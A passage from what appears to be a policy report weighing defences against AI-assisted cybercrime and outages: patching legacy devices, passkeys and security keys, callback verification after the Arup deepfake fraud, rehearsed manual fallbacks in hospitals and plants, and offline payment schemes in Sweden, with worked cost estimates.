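Some equipment is difficult or impossible to patch. Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming* quotes Whitehouse as pointing out that old technology receives no updates once its maker stops supporting it. A hospital scanner may run for 15 years on an operating system that its maker supported for ten. An industrial controller in a water plant may have updates available, but installing one can mean stopping the plant.

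Certification can also delay patches. Beattie and colleagues mentioned in 2002 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required fixed configurations on some certified medical systems. The FDA now says it does not usually need to review changes made only to improve a device's security, so a hospital should not accept certification as a manufacturer's routine excuse for delaying patches.

The alternative is to make the flaw difficult to reach:

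- List every such device, with its software version and the date when support ends.
- Take it off the internet and put it on a separate part of the network, where it can exchange data only with the few machines it needs.
- Turn off services that nobody uses, and filter out traffic that matches known attacks.
- Let the maker's engineers connect only when staff open the connection, because a permanent remote-access link would undo the separation.
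- Buy the replacement before support ends, and ask suppliers in the contract how many years of patches they promise.

If an infusion pump is separated from the hospital network, a nurse may have to update its drug settings by hand, which introduces errors. Separation may also be too much for a small water utility to manage. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that technology companies and the US government help small businesses, open-source projects and utilities with funds, expertise and free tools.

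### A capacity and a rule

A hospital can have the capacity to patch quickly without always using it. That capacity requires an accurate list of software, staff who can install an urgent fix at a weekend, a test copy, and a practised way to reverse a bad patch. Being able to reverse patches matters most as attackers get faster. Suppose it cuts the cost of an outage from $100,000 to $20,000. The expected cost of installing a patch at once on the exposed server then falls from $2,000 to $400, however quickly attackers move. With 30 urgent patches a year, the hospital saves $48,000. If the capacity costs $35,000 a year, it passes the climate test in a future where AI changes little. It is worth more if AI triples the number of patches. Reversing a poisoned update does not undo a theft it has carried out, so the other checks remain necessary.

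The capacity would be wasteful for a dental practice with six laptops and an online booking service. Leaving automatic updates on is the sensible measure for such a firm, and it costs almost nothing.

A rule to patch everything at once fails the test. On the sheltered server, it costs $1,150 more per patch than waiting a week, though less than waiting the usual 43 days. On a machine where a failed patch would stop cancer treatment and cost $1 million, patching at once has an expected cost of $20,000, compared with $7,150 for waiting 43 days, if the attack risk is the same as for the sheltered server. The loss is largest if AI changes little, but the rule would also do harm in a future with many poisoned updates, because it removes the time in which someone might notice them.

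## Proving who is signing in and who is calling

Impersonation doesn't require a software flaw, because the victim hands over the password or the money. Phishing-resistant authentication protects accounts against this by having people sign in with a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site. Out-of-band verification protects payments and other decisions by checking requests through a separate channel that the requester did not choose, such as a call to the number in the staff directory.

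### Impersonation with AI

Written messages are the most common form. Chat tools can now write a fluent e-mail in a chief executive's style, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment fraudsters who use them to hold thousands of conversations, each different. *When Robots Go Phishing*, from the transatlantic think tank GMF, warns that AI translation is leading to more attacks on organisations that use less widely read languages. Attackers' clumsy grammar in those languages presumably used to make their messages easier to spot.

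Fraudsters also clone voices. In a "distress" scam, a grandparent hears what sounds like a grandchild who has been in an accident and needs money at once. Faking live video takes a little more work. Rob Greig, chief information officer of the engineering firm Arup, made a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software in about 45 minutes, according to the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025). He didn't find it very convincing, but a professional fraudster might do better.

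The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than the year before. For the first time, it separately counted complaints that mention AI, as PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
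|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and has the company pay money into the wrong account.

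The 4.3 percent is probably too low. As PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains, the figure covers schemes in which the complaint refers to AI, and someone who receives a well-written e-mail usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how much AI was involved. But a mention of AI does not prove that the fraud would have failed without it.

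Businesses reported losing about $3 billion to email compromise in cases where nobody mentioned AI, so a good payment procedure could already prevent large losses, whatever AI's true share of this fraud.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference and saw what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. According to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), he was the only real person on the call, and the fraudsters had made the others from video and audio on YouTube.

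The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that an Arup employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. The fraud was discovered only when staff contacted headquarters, according to the Macao government, which used the case to warn its own residents.

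The fakes were cruder than one might expect from the sum. In *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written answer to a legislator, Hong Kong's security secretary said the fraudsters had prerecorded the meeting and there was no real interaction. They ended it on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message.

Greig called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", because nobody broke into Arup's systems. Better sign-in security would therefore not have prevented it, but calling the financial officer on a number the company already had very probably would have.

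The police now suggest tests for a suspicious video call, such as asking the caller to make specific gestures or switching to another language, according to IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body. Either test would probably have exposed a recording. Both are weaker against a live fake and will get weaker as the software improves, whereas calling back does not depend on the quality of the fake.

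### How a passkey resists a false site

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone, computer or password manager stores for one site, and that its owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that does the same job. When someone registers, the device creates a pair of keys for that site. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Signing in then works like this:

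1. The site sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a key that it created for that address, and the user approves its use with a touch, fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge together with the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

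If an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the company's sign-in page at a slightly different address, the device signs nothing because it has no key for that address. Passing on a challenge from the genuine site doesn't help the attacker, because the browser still supplies the false address. An old signature won't work either, because each sign-in uses a new challenge.

An employee can be completely fooled by the false page and still have nothing to give away. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, quotes a draft definition from NIST, the US standards agency, that requires protection to work "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". The measure holds up well against AI because more convincing prose and voices influence a person's judgement, and the key does not depend on that judgement.

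One-time codes are different because a person can type them into the wrong page. The internet company Cloudflare (2022) described how attackers exploit this. A fake page asks an employee for a password and immediately sends it to the attacker, who enters it on the genuine site. When that site asks for a code, the fake page asks the employee for it, and the attacker uses it before it expires. Codes sent by text have another weakness, since a thief can trick the phone company into moving the victim's number to another SIM card. The security journalist Brian Krebs explained this on KrebsOnSecurity (2018) but still thought text codes were better than a password alone.

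### Evidence from companies

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages within a minute, linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page. The attackers had registered the copy's web address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to notice. Three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried those passwords on the real site but could not sign in, because every Cloudflare employee needs a security key to open any application.

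Twilio, which sends text messages and calls on behalf of other companies, faced a very similar attack at about the same time. Some of its staff also entered their details, and the intruders reached internal tools and customer data. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) reported that the attack affected 209 customers and 93 users of Authy, its app for generating sign-in codes. Twilio afterwards gave all its employees security keys.

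The attackers had three correct passwords, and according to Cloudflare's logs, the security key requirement stopped them. This is stronger evidence than a difference in outcomes alone, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Cloudflare sells security products, and it also blocked the false site on company devices within minutes.

The breach at Twilio also shows that the security of sign-in codes depends on whoever delivers them. Okta, which manages sign-ins for other firms, used Twilio to send some of its customers' codes by text. According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, Twilio told the company that intruders had accessed data relevant to Okta.

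Google provides evidence on a larger scale. In early 2017 it began requiring staff to use security keys instead of codes from an app, and by July 2018 none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a reported or confirmed takeover of a work account. This is Google's own claim, and there was no comparison group. Sophos News' *Google hasn't suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) called the result remarkable but pointed out that phishers might still have stolen something from staff. The evidence on cost is weaker. Yubico's *Google defends against account takeovers and reduces IT costs* claims 92 percent fewer support incidents, but Yubico makes the keys.

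Current US guidance is in line with this evidence. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, which NIST published in final form in July 2025, states that passwords are not phishing-resistant and sets three levels of assurance. At level 2, a service must offer its users a phishing-resistant option, and at level 3 it must require one, with a private key that cannot leave the device, according to Morgan, who writes for the sign-in company WWPass. Many passkeys do leave the device, because Apple, Google and others copy them between a user's devices in case one is lost. NIST accepts these synced passkeys at level 2, according to Corbado, another vendor.

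| Sign-in method | Can a false site use what it collects? | Another weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, until the owner changes it | People reuse passwords on other sites |
| Code by text | Yes, for a few minutes | Theft of the phone number |
| Code from an app | Yes, usually for under a minute | Intruders may add their own device to the account |
| Synced passkey | No | Takeover of the account that copies the keys |
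| Security key | No | Loss of the key without a spare |

### Ways around the key

When an organisation strengthens one way of signing in, attackers have more reason to try the others. The most common way in is a weaker method that the organisation never switched off. If a site accepts either a passkey or a password with a text code, an attacker can use a fake page to tell users that passkeys are not working and ask for the password and code instead. A service can meet the level 2 requirement and still have this problem, because it only has to offer a stronger method, not require it.

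Attackers can also get in through account recovery. People lose phones, so every service needs a way to let them back in. If the service e-mails them a link, a thief who controls the e-mail account can get in without the key. Adding a new device is just as sensitive. The intruders at Twilio registered their own devices on the 93 Authy accounts.

One call to a help desk can undo all of this. In September 2023 attackers reportedly phoned the IT help desk of the American casino company MGM Resorts, posed as an employee and got that person's access reset. Slot machines and room keys stopped working, and MGM told investors that the attack would cost it about $100 million. In April 2025 intruders got into the British retailer Marks and Spencer, which stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that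 the attackers had used impersonation and that a third party was involved. Neither attack is known to have depended on AI, but a cloned voice would make such a call easier for someone who does not sound like the employee.

Attackers can also steal a session. After a user signs in, the site gives the browser a token so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. An attacker who copies the token with malicious software can use the account until the token expires, and one who controls the computer remotely can use the account directly. The false page in the Cloudflare case tried to install remote-control software on the machines of anyone who completed the code step. Twilio's response included revoking active sessions and making tokens refresh more often. Short sessions limit the damage, but staff have to sign in more often.

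### Checking a request through another channel

The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) lists callbacks on numbers checked in advance, "safe words", and decision trees for high-risk requests among emerging good practice. A workable procedure for an organisation would go like this:

1. Decide which requests trigger a check. New payees, changed bank details, large payments, requests for many people's records and resets of someone's sign-in all belong on the list, and so does any request to keep a payment secret. The type of request should decide, because a good fake will not look suspicious.
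2. End the conversation and call back on a number already on file. The number in the message, or in the signature below it, may belong to the attacker. For a supplier's new bank details, use the number that was on file before the change.
3. Have a second person approve the request, after checking it independently. If the approver only asks the first employee whether the call was convincing, the second approval adds nothing.
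4. Hold the first payment to changed bank details for a day or two, and notify the supplier's old contact. A supplier who never asked for a change then has time to object.
5. Apply the rule to everyone, including the chief executive, and never punish anyone for an unnecessary check. More than 90 percent of the reports that Cloudflare's staff make to its security team turn out to be harmless, and the company still encourages them to report anything odd.

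Before resetting an employee's account, help desks should call the employee back on the number on file and have the employee's manager confirm the reset separately. Administrators' accounts give access to everything else, so it is reasonable to reset them only in person. A face on a screen is poor proof of identity. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to obtain HK$200,000 in online loans.

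A family can agree on a code word for emergencies. They should choose it face to face and keep it out of their messages. A caller who claims to be in trouble has to supply the word without any hint. A caller who can't may just be a frightened relative who has forgotten it, so the sensible step is to hang up and ring the relative's usual number.

Calling back fails if the thief controls the number, but this is fairly rare. The FBI received 971 complaints about stolen phone numbers in 2025, with losses of $17 million. A bigger gap is investment fraud, which makes up about 70 percent of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Its victims often send money to a fake trading platform on the advice of a new acquaintance or a faked celebrity, so they have no trusted number to call. Out-of-band verification would therefore do little about most of the reported AI losses, but it suits cases where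 the criminal pretends to be someone the victim already knows.

### What the checks and keys cost

Suppose a hospital's finance office makes 5,000 checks a year and each takes ten minutes. That is 50,000 minutes, or about 830 staff hours, which costs about $33,000 at $40 an hour. The average loss in the FBI's complaints about business email compromise was about $123,000. If the checks stop four out of five such frauds, the break-even calculation from earlier gives these results:

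| Rule | Checks a year | Staff hours | Yearly cost | Break-even chance of a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nearly every payment request | 5,000 | 830 | $33,000 | 34% |
| Check new payees, changed details and large payments | 500 | 83 | $3,300 | 3.4% |

At the average loss, the broad rule is hard to justify, because few hospitals face a one-in-three chance of such a fraud every year. The narrow rule is easy to justify if most of the danger lies in those 500 requests. For an organisation that could lose as much as Arup did, even the broad rule breaks even at a yearly chance of fraud of about 0.16 percent, or one in 600.

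The narrow rule should apply to the total paid to a new account, since a criminal who knows the limit will split the money into smaller payments. The table also leaves out the effects of delay. A small supplier may need its payment on the day it is due, and a two-day hold could leave it without enough money for wages.

Security keys cost less than people tend to expect. In 2018, Google's supplier sold a basic key for $20. Two keys each for 500 employees would cost $20,000, and an hour of each employee's time for setup would cost another $20,000. Spread over five years, that is $8,000 a year. If replacements and help for people who are locked out add $12,000 a year, the total is $20,000 a year.

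In Sophos's ransomware survey, recovery cost victims $1.7 million on average. If keys prevent half of the losses from break-ins on that scale, they pay for themselves when the yearly chance of such a break-in is about 2.4 percent. If attackers respond by phoning the help desk and the keys prevent only a tenth of the losses, the break-even chance rises to almost 12 percent. Most of the keys' value may therefore depend on how the organisation handles resets, which costs little to fix.

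### Who bears the hidden costs

For a bank's customers or a hospital's patients, the main risk is being locked out. Someone whose only passkey was on a stolen phone may be unable to reach their money or test results that day. An employee can keep a second key in a drawer, but few members of the public will buy one. Some people have an old phone, share one with a relative or use a library computer. A public service needs another route for these people, such as visiting a branch with an identity document, and has to guard it as carefully as the main one. Phones may also be unsuitable on hospital wards, where nurses share machines and wear gloves.

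Synced passkeys also make people depend on the few companies that copy the keys, mainly Apple, Google and Microsoft. If one of them closes an account by mistake, its owner may lose the keys to many other services at once. A thief who takes over the account could gain them all. This dependence grows as more people use synced passkeys, and the FIDO Alliance's site carries a report that more than 500 million Amazon customers have enabled passkeys. An organisation can avoid the dependence for its own staff by issuing security keys, whose private keys never leave the device. A private person can register passkeys with two suppliers, though most won't.

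### Which of the two qualify

Phishing-resistant sign-in is a no-regret measure for the staff of most organisations that would suffer badly from a break-in, provided that the organisations also switch off weaker methods and protect resets. The 2022 campaign did damage although its victims reported no use of AI, so the measure is useful even if AI changes little. The benefit is clearest for administrators' accounts, where a few keys protect everything else. An organisation that buys keys but doesn't change how its help desk handles resets may get very little for the money.

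Offering passkeys to the public is at least low-regret. Making them the only way to sign in fails the climate test wherever it shuts out people without a suitable device, because they lose access however AI threats develop. Requiring passkeys is still a much smaller imposition than compulsory identity checks for the whole public, because a passkey proves that the same key has returned without revealing who holds it.

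Limited use of out-of-band verification is a no-regret measure for organisations that pay suppliers or reset access on request. Checking every payment this way is worthwhile only where a single fraud could be very large.

Agreeing on a family code word is a low-regret measure. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, or about four cents for each of America's roughly 130 million households. Even if true losses are 20 times as high, the money saved would barely justify a ten-minute conversation. Families may still want a code word because the fright is worse than the financial loss, and because cloned voices may become much more common. Hanging up and calling the person back gives most of the same protection and only requires knowing their number.

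## Keeping work going by hand when systems fail

A manual fallback is a rehearsed way of keeping an essential service going without its usual digital systems. It lets nurses, drivers and machine operators carry on, usually at a lower capacity, while their organisation rebuilds those systems from backups. Rebuilding took Maersk weeks.

Suppose a hospital normally sees 400 patients a day and can manage 160 on paper. Each day without its systems adds 240 patients to the backlog, which reaches 2,400 after ten days. If the hospital then adds evening clinics and sees 440 patients a day, it clears 40 a day and needs 60 days to catch up. Raising the paper capacity to 200 would cut the backlog to 2,000, and restoring the systems two days sooner would cut it to 1,920, so the fallback and faster recovery compete for money. These figures are upper limits, because some patients would go to another hospital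 or give up.

Planners need to know more than the capacity of a manual fallback. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* also lists how long the fallback takes to start, the conditions in which it is safe, the staff it needs, its error rate, the work of entering records afterwards, and how long people can keep it up.

### Setting one up

1. Find the functions that cannot stop. In a hospital these include the emergency department, the pharmacy and the laboratory. Billing can wait for some days.
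2. Set the lowest acceptable output for each function, and decide what to stop. Some work is more dangerous by hand than postponed, such as a complicated drug infusion that a computer normally controls.
3. Keep what the work requires: paper forms, radios, hand-operated valves, keys to electronic doors, cash. Ward staff also need a recent printed list of patients with their medicines and allergies, locked away because it is confidential.
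4. Name the people who will do each job on every shift, including nights, and train them.
5. Rehearse with the network off. Staff who only talk through the plan may not notice that the telephones use the same network as the computers. Starting with one ward, with the computers ready to switch back on, limits the risk to patients.
6. Plan for entering the paper records afterwards. Ten days at 160 patients a day leaves 1,600 records, or 400 hours of typing at 15 minutes each. Allergies and current medicines should go in first, because a doctor may rely on them the next day.

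### An aluminium company and a power grid

Ransomware struck Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, on 19 March 2019. According to Briggs (2019), all 35,000 worked with pen and paper for the first days, and retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return. Briggs wrote *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

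The fallback worked much better in some parts of the company than in others. Four of the five business areas kept production close to normal with labour-intensive manual procedures, according to Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, makes parts to order for more than 30,000 customers. Two days after the attack it was at about half its normal capacity, Norsk Hydro (2019) told investors, and after a week it was at 70 to 80 percent.

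Norsk Hydro's finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, said the critical problem was finding each customer's order and the recipe for making it (BusinessLIVE, *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology*, 2019). This probably explains much of the difference between the smelters and the extrusion plants, since a smelter can go on making the same metal for a while, but workers at an extrusion plant have to know which customer wants which shape.

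Some sites had this information on paper, mostly by luck. Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a Belgian sales manager who had printed the whole order book hours before anyone discovered the attack. The plant built a complete manual system around it. In Pennsylvania, an executive phoned the manager of the Cressona plant and told him to print as much as possible before staff unplugged the servers, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Only the Hamburg site had planned ahead. Its emergency plan included lists of 16,000 spare parts that staff had printed months earlier.

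Norsk Hydro estimated its losses in the first full week at 300 million to 350 million kroner, mostly from Extruded Solutions. That was about two-fifths of the total cost, which the company later put at around 800 million kroner, so a fallback that takes a week to organise misses the period when it is most useful.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of the systems that run three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American security institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information centre, E-ISAC, reports that the attackers also damaged the equipment that operators would have needed to restore power remotely. They flooded one company's call centre with calls, so customers could not report outages.

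Staff travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, power was back within one to six hours, but the computer systems took months to recover fully. The distributors could restore power this way because the grid's design still allowed manual operation. SANS and E-ISAC advise operators to rehearse cutting remote access and separating control systems from other networks. They also expect the next attack to differ, so a crew that has practised only one scenario may be badly prepared.

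### When the fallback depends on the same thing

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of failures lasting about 90 seconds cut off all electricity in mainland Spain and Portugal. The blackout affected some 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed it to many interacting technical factors, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026). Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

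The Iberian blackout left people needing a fallback without any attack on the grid, which strengthens the case for having one even if AI changes little. But the blackout also disabled many mobile phones and card terminals, which a fallback might rely on, and The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* describes people stranded on trains. A plan that replaces computers with mobile phones, or relies on a photocopier for paper forms, may fail within hours in a blackout.

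An organisation may also depend on a supplier whose systems it cannot operate by hand. Change Healthcare, a US company that passes prescriptions, insurance claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, suffered a ransomware attack on 21 February 2024. About three weeks later the American Hospital Association (AHA) surveyed all US hospitals and received nearly 1,000 replies. AHA (2024) reports that 94 percent of respondents were losing money because of the attack and 74 percent saw effects on patient care. Of the more than 80 percent whose cash flow suffered, nearly 60 percent reported a revenue effect of at least $1 million a day.

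Most of the hospitals had workarounds, but these were very labour-intensive. According to Becker's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*, 81 percent of hospitals in the same survey called their workarounds only somewhat successful, 11 percent called them unsuccessful, and 67 percent found it difficult to switch to another company. Hospitals with serious problems may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high for the country as a whole.

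The useful fallbacks in the Change Healthcare hack were a second supplier and cash reserves. The American Hospital Association later said that the harm varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its alternative suppliers and its reliance on Change. Becker's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* reports that Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, lent affected providers $9.03 billion in 2024, so even billing was a function that many hospitals could not interrupt for long. A hospital can prepare by keeping a contract with a second billing company and sending it a few claims every month to check that the connection works.

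### Deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

Treating patients with paper records can be dangerous, according to SecureWorld (2024). Staff may not know what medicines patients take or what they are allergic to, someone has to carry laboratory results by hand, and nurses cannot watch monitors from a distance.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated the effect of ransomware attacks on deaths by linking a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier draft with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

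The researchers compared patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began with patients whose stay there had ended in the previous five weeks. Very sick patients tend to stay longer, so those in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, and this comparison alone would mislead. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals without an attack, in the same state but a different region. Before adjusting for patients' characteristics, patients present on the day were more likely to die in hospital than the earlier patients, by 2.8 percentage points at the unattacked hospitals and 4.0 points at the attacked ones. The difference of 1.2 points is the estimated effect of the attack.

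After adjusting for age, illness and other characteristics, Neprash and colleagues estimated that the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points. When they used hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group, the estimate was 1.40 points. Since about 3.7 percent of patients normally died, deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent, or one more death for every 70 to 80 patients in hospital when the attack began.

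The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers that estimate to 1.15 points and widens the interval so that it just includes zero. The main estimate in the earlier draft was 0.77 points, and there would be a 7 percent chance of a result at least that large if attacks had no effect. The published version compares attacked hospitals with more closely matched ones, which may explain the change.

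The draft also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. One possible explanation is that some patients would have died soon anyway. Another is that attacks delayed discharges, so deaths that would have happened at home happened in hospital instead. In either case, the increase of a third would overstate the number of lives lost.

Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week, and their patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the missing emergency visits, and deaths among their own patients did not rise measurably. They might not be able to absorb those visits if an AI-enabled attack disabled every hospital in a region at once.

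The study does not record which hospitals had rehearsed working on paper. It is good evidence that losing the systems harms patients, but it cannot show how much of that harm a better fallback would prevent.

### National fallbacks

Sweden prepares its whole population for disruption. The government sent every household a brochure on crisis and war in 2018 and an updated one in 2024. It asks people to be able to manage for a week without outside help, with stored water, food, warm clothes, a battery radio and cash. The state can also call on anyone aged 16 to 70 to serve in an emergency. Taiwan has a similar handbook and can also learn from a long outage in February 2023, when damage to two undersea cables left residents of its Matsu islands with a weak radio link as their main internet connection for about seven weeks.

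George Franco, a retired US Army officer, argues in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the United States should learn from both countries. Americans are used to receiving help from other regions after a disaster, but an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once. Franco wants organisations to copy the American military's habit of planning four ways to do anything essential, each for use when the previous one fails. Four would be excessive for most offices, but the reasoning about simultaneous failures is sound, and it also applies to a hospital that expects to borrow staff from nearby hospitals.

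In May 2026, the US agency CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks operators of essential services to prepare to keep working while disconnected from the internet and their suppliers. AHA (2026) reports that operators should also practise replacing systems or switching to manual ones in case isolation fails. This ability would also be useful if a government had to shut down networks or AI systems deliberately. In July, CISA and its Australian counterpart published more detailed advice (CISA, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that the guidance is not binding, but expects courts, insurers and regulators to refer to it after an incident.

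### Paying when the network is down

Sweden uses little cash, so a data outage can stop people from buying food. Until recently, offline payment was limited and did not work for contactless cards or phones, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. In October 2025 the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, agreed on offline card payments with banks, card companies and shops, and the new arrangement started on 1 July 2026. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) says it covers essential goods such as food, medicine and fuel at staffed petrol stations, for most adults with a card from a participating bank.

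To pay offline, the customer inserts a physical card and enters the PIN. The chip approves the purchase, up to a set amount, without contacting the bank. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* says the agreement is meant for data outages of up to seven days.

Because the bank cannot check the account during the outage, some customers could spend money they do not have. Limits on how much customers can spend and what they can buy keep the resulting losses small. Iceland, which introduced a similar scheme on the same date, set the basic limit at 50,000 krónur per card, roughly $400 (RegAlert, 2026).

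The Swedish arrangement still requires a working terminal, so it would be of little use in a long power cut. Cash works without electricity if the shop can open its till and the staff can add up prices by hand. PaySpace Magazine's *Riksbank prioritises offline payments in contingency planning* reports that the Riksbank's governor, Erik Thedéen, wants a law requiring sellers of essential goods to accept cash. He also urged people to use cash and physical cards regularly. This is useful practice, because a customer who always pays by phone may have forgotten their card's PIN, and a shop that rarely takes cash may have no change.

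Households can follow this advice at almost no cost, and it is useful whenever a phone battery dies or a bank's system fails. A duty to accept cash costs more, because shops and banks have to count, store and transport it. It also helps people who cannot use digital payments, whatever threats emerge. The Riksbank is now studying whether Swish, Sweden's most popular phone payment service, could work offline too.

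### What rehearsal costs

Rehearsing manual procedures takes staff away from their work, and much of the equipment has no other use. A hospital without a planned fallback would still have whatever its staff could improvise, as Norsk Hydro's employees did with some success.

Suppose a hospital whose systems have failed could see 60 patients a day if its staff improvised and 160 if they had rehearsed. Of the additional 100 patients, 40 are urgent, and treating them without delay is worth $1,000 each. Treating the other 60 is worth $500 each. Rehearsing in every department costs $80,000 a year, of which $64,000 pays 400 staff for four hours at $40 an hour and $16,000 buys forms, radios and similar supplies. Rehearsing only in the departments that cannot stop involves 100 staff, costs $20,000 in total and still lets the hospital treat the 40 urgent patients. If the hospital spent the $16,000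 on supplies but never practised, it would see only ten more patients a day than by improvising, all of them non-urgent.

| Average outage a year | Forms and radios, no rehearsal | Rehearsal in departments that cannot stop | Rehearsal everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −$11,000 | +$20,000 | −$10,000 |
| 2 days | −$6,000 | +$60,000 | +$60,000 |
| 10 days | +$34,000 | +$380,000 | +$620,000 |

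The unrehearsed fallback fails the climate test because it loses money unless outages are common. It could also create false reassurance, which the table doesn't include. The limited rehearsal passes in every row. Extending it to the rest of the hospital costs another $60,000 and is worth $30,000 per day of outage, so it pays only if outages average more than two days a year.

The table also leaves out deaths. If 100 older patients are in the hospital when an attack begins, the estimate by Neprash and colleagues implies 1.27 more deaths. With a 5 percent yearly chance of an attack and the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value preventing a death, the expected loss is $635,000 a year. Preventing one in fifty of those deaths would be enough for rehearsal everywhere to pass in the top row too. Nobody has measured what share rehearsal prevents, and a careless drill on a busy ward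 could itself harm a patient, so the figure supports measuring that share more than it supports drilling every department.

There is a strong case that a manual fallback is a no-regret measure for departments that cannot stop, at least in a hospital that expects about a day of outage a year. For a firm that can close for a week without hurting anyone, even a modest drill may cost more than it saves. Almost any manufacturer could justify printing a current order book or parts list every week, because it costs so little.

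### Plants with no manual mode

Manual fallback depends on people still being able to do the work. Norsk Hydro kept its smelters running by hand but had to shut several automated production lines. In Ukraine, someone could drive to a substation and close a breaker, but a newer installation may have no manual control, or no crew near enough to reach it. People also lose these skills, perhaps faster once AI does the routine work, and retired volunteers will not be available forever.

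An operator should check that a plant has a manual mode before writing a plan that relies on it. Adding a manual mode to a running plant may mean rebuilding the controls, which could cost far more than the outages it would shorten. Specifying hand-operated valves and breakers when equipment is due for replacement is much cheaper and could be a low-regret measure, if staff keep practising with them.

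Every plant should at least be able to shut down safely. Halvor Molland of Norsk Hydro told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents, and that the company's next concern was uncontrolled emissions. Franco suggests that inadequate preparation for shutting down and restarting manually may have been a key lapse in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast.

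A small, separate computer system can also take the place of manual work. After the attack on Norsk Hydro, the IT team in Tønder, Denmark, bought a new server and 25 new PCs, quickly wrote a simple program for the shop floor, and trained staff at four plants to use it. A company could keep such a system ready, disconnected from the main network, with a weekly copy of its orders. It would still need electricity and people who had practised with it, and whoever loads the weekly copy would have to make sure it contains no malicious software.

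## Detecting outbreaks early, whatever their origin

An epidemic can overwhelm a hospital even if its computers are working. Preparing for an epidemic includes detecting it early, slowing its spread and protecting the staff who treat the sick. In August 2026, several American authors argued that these preparations are worth making whatever happens with AI.

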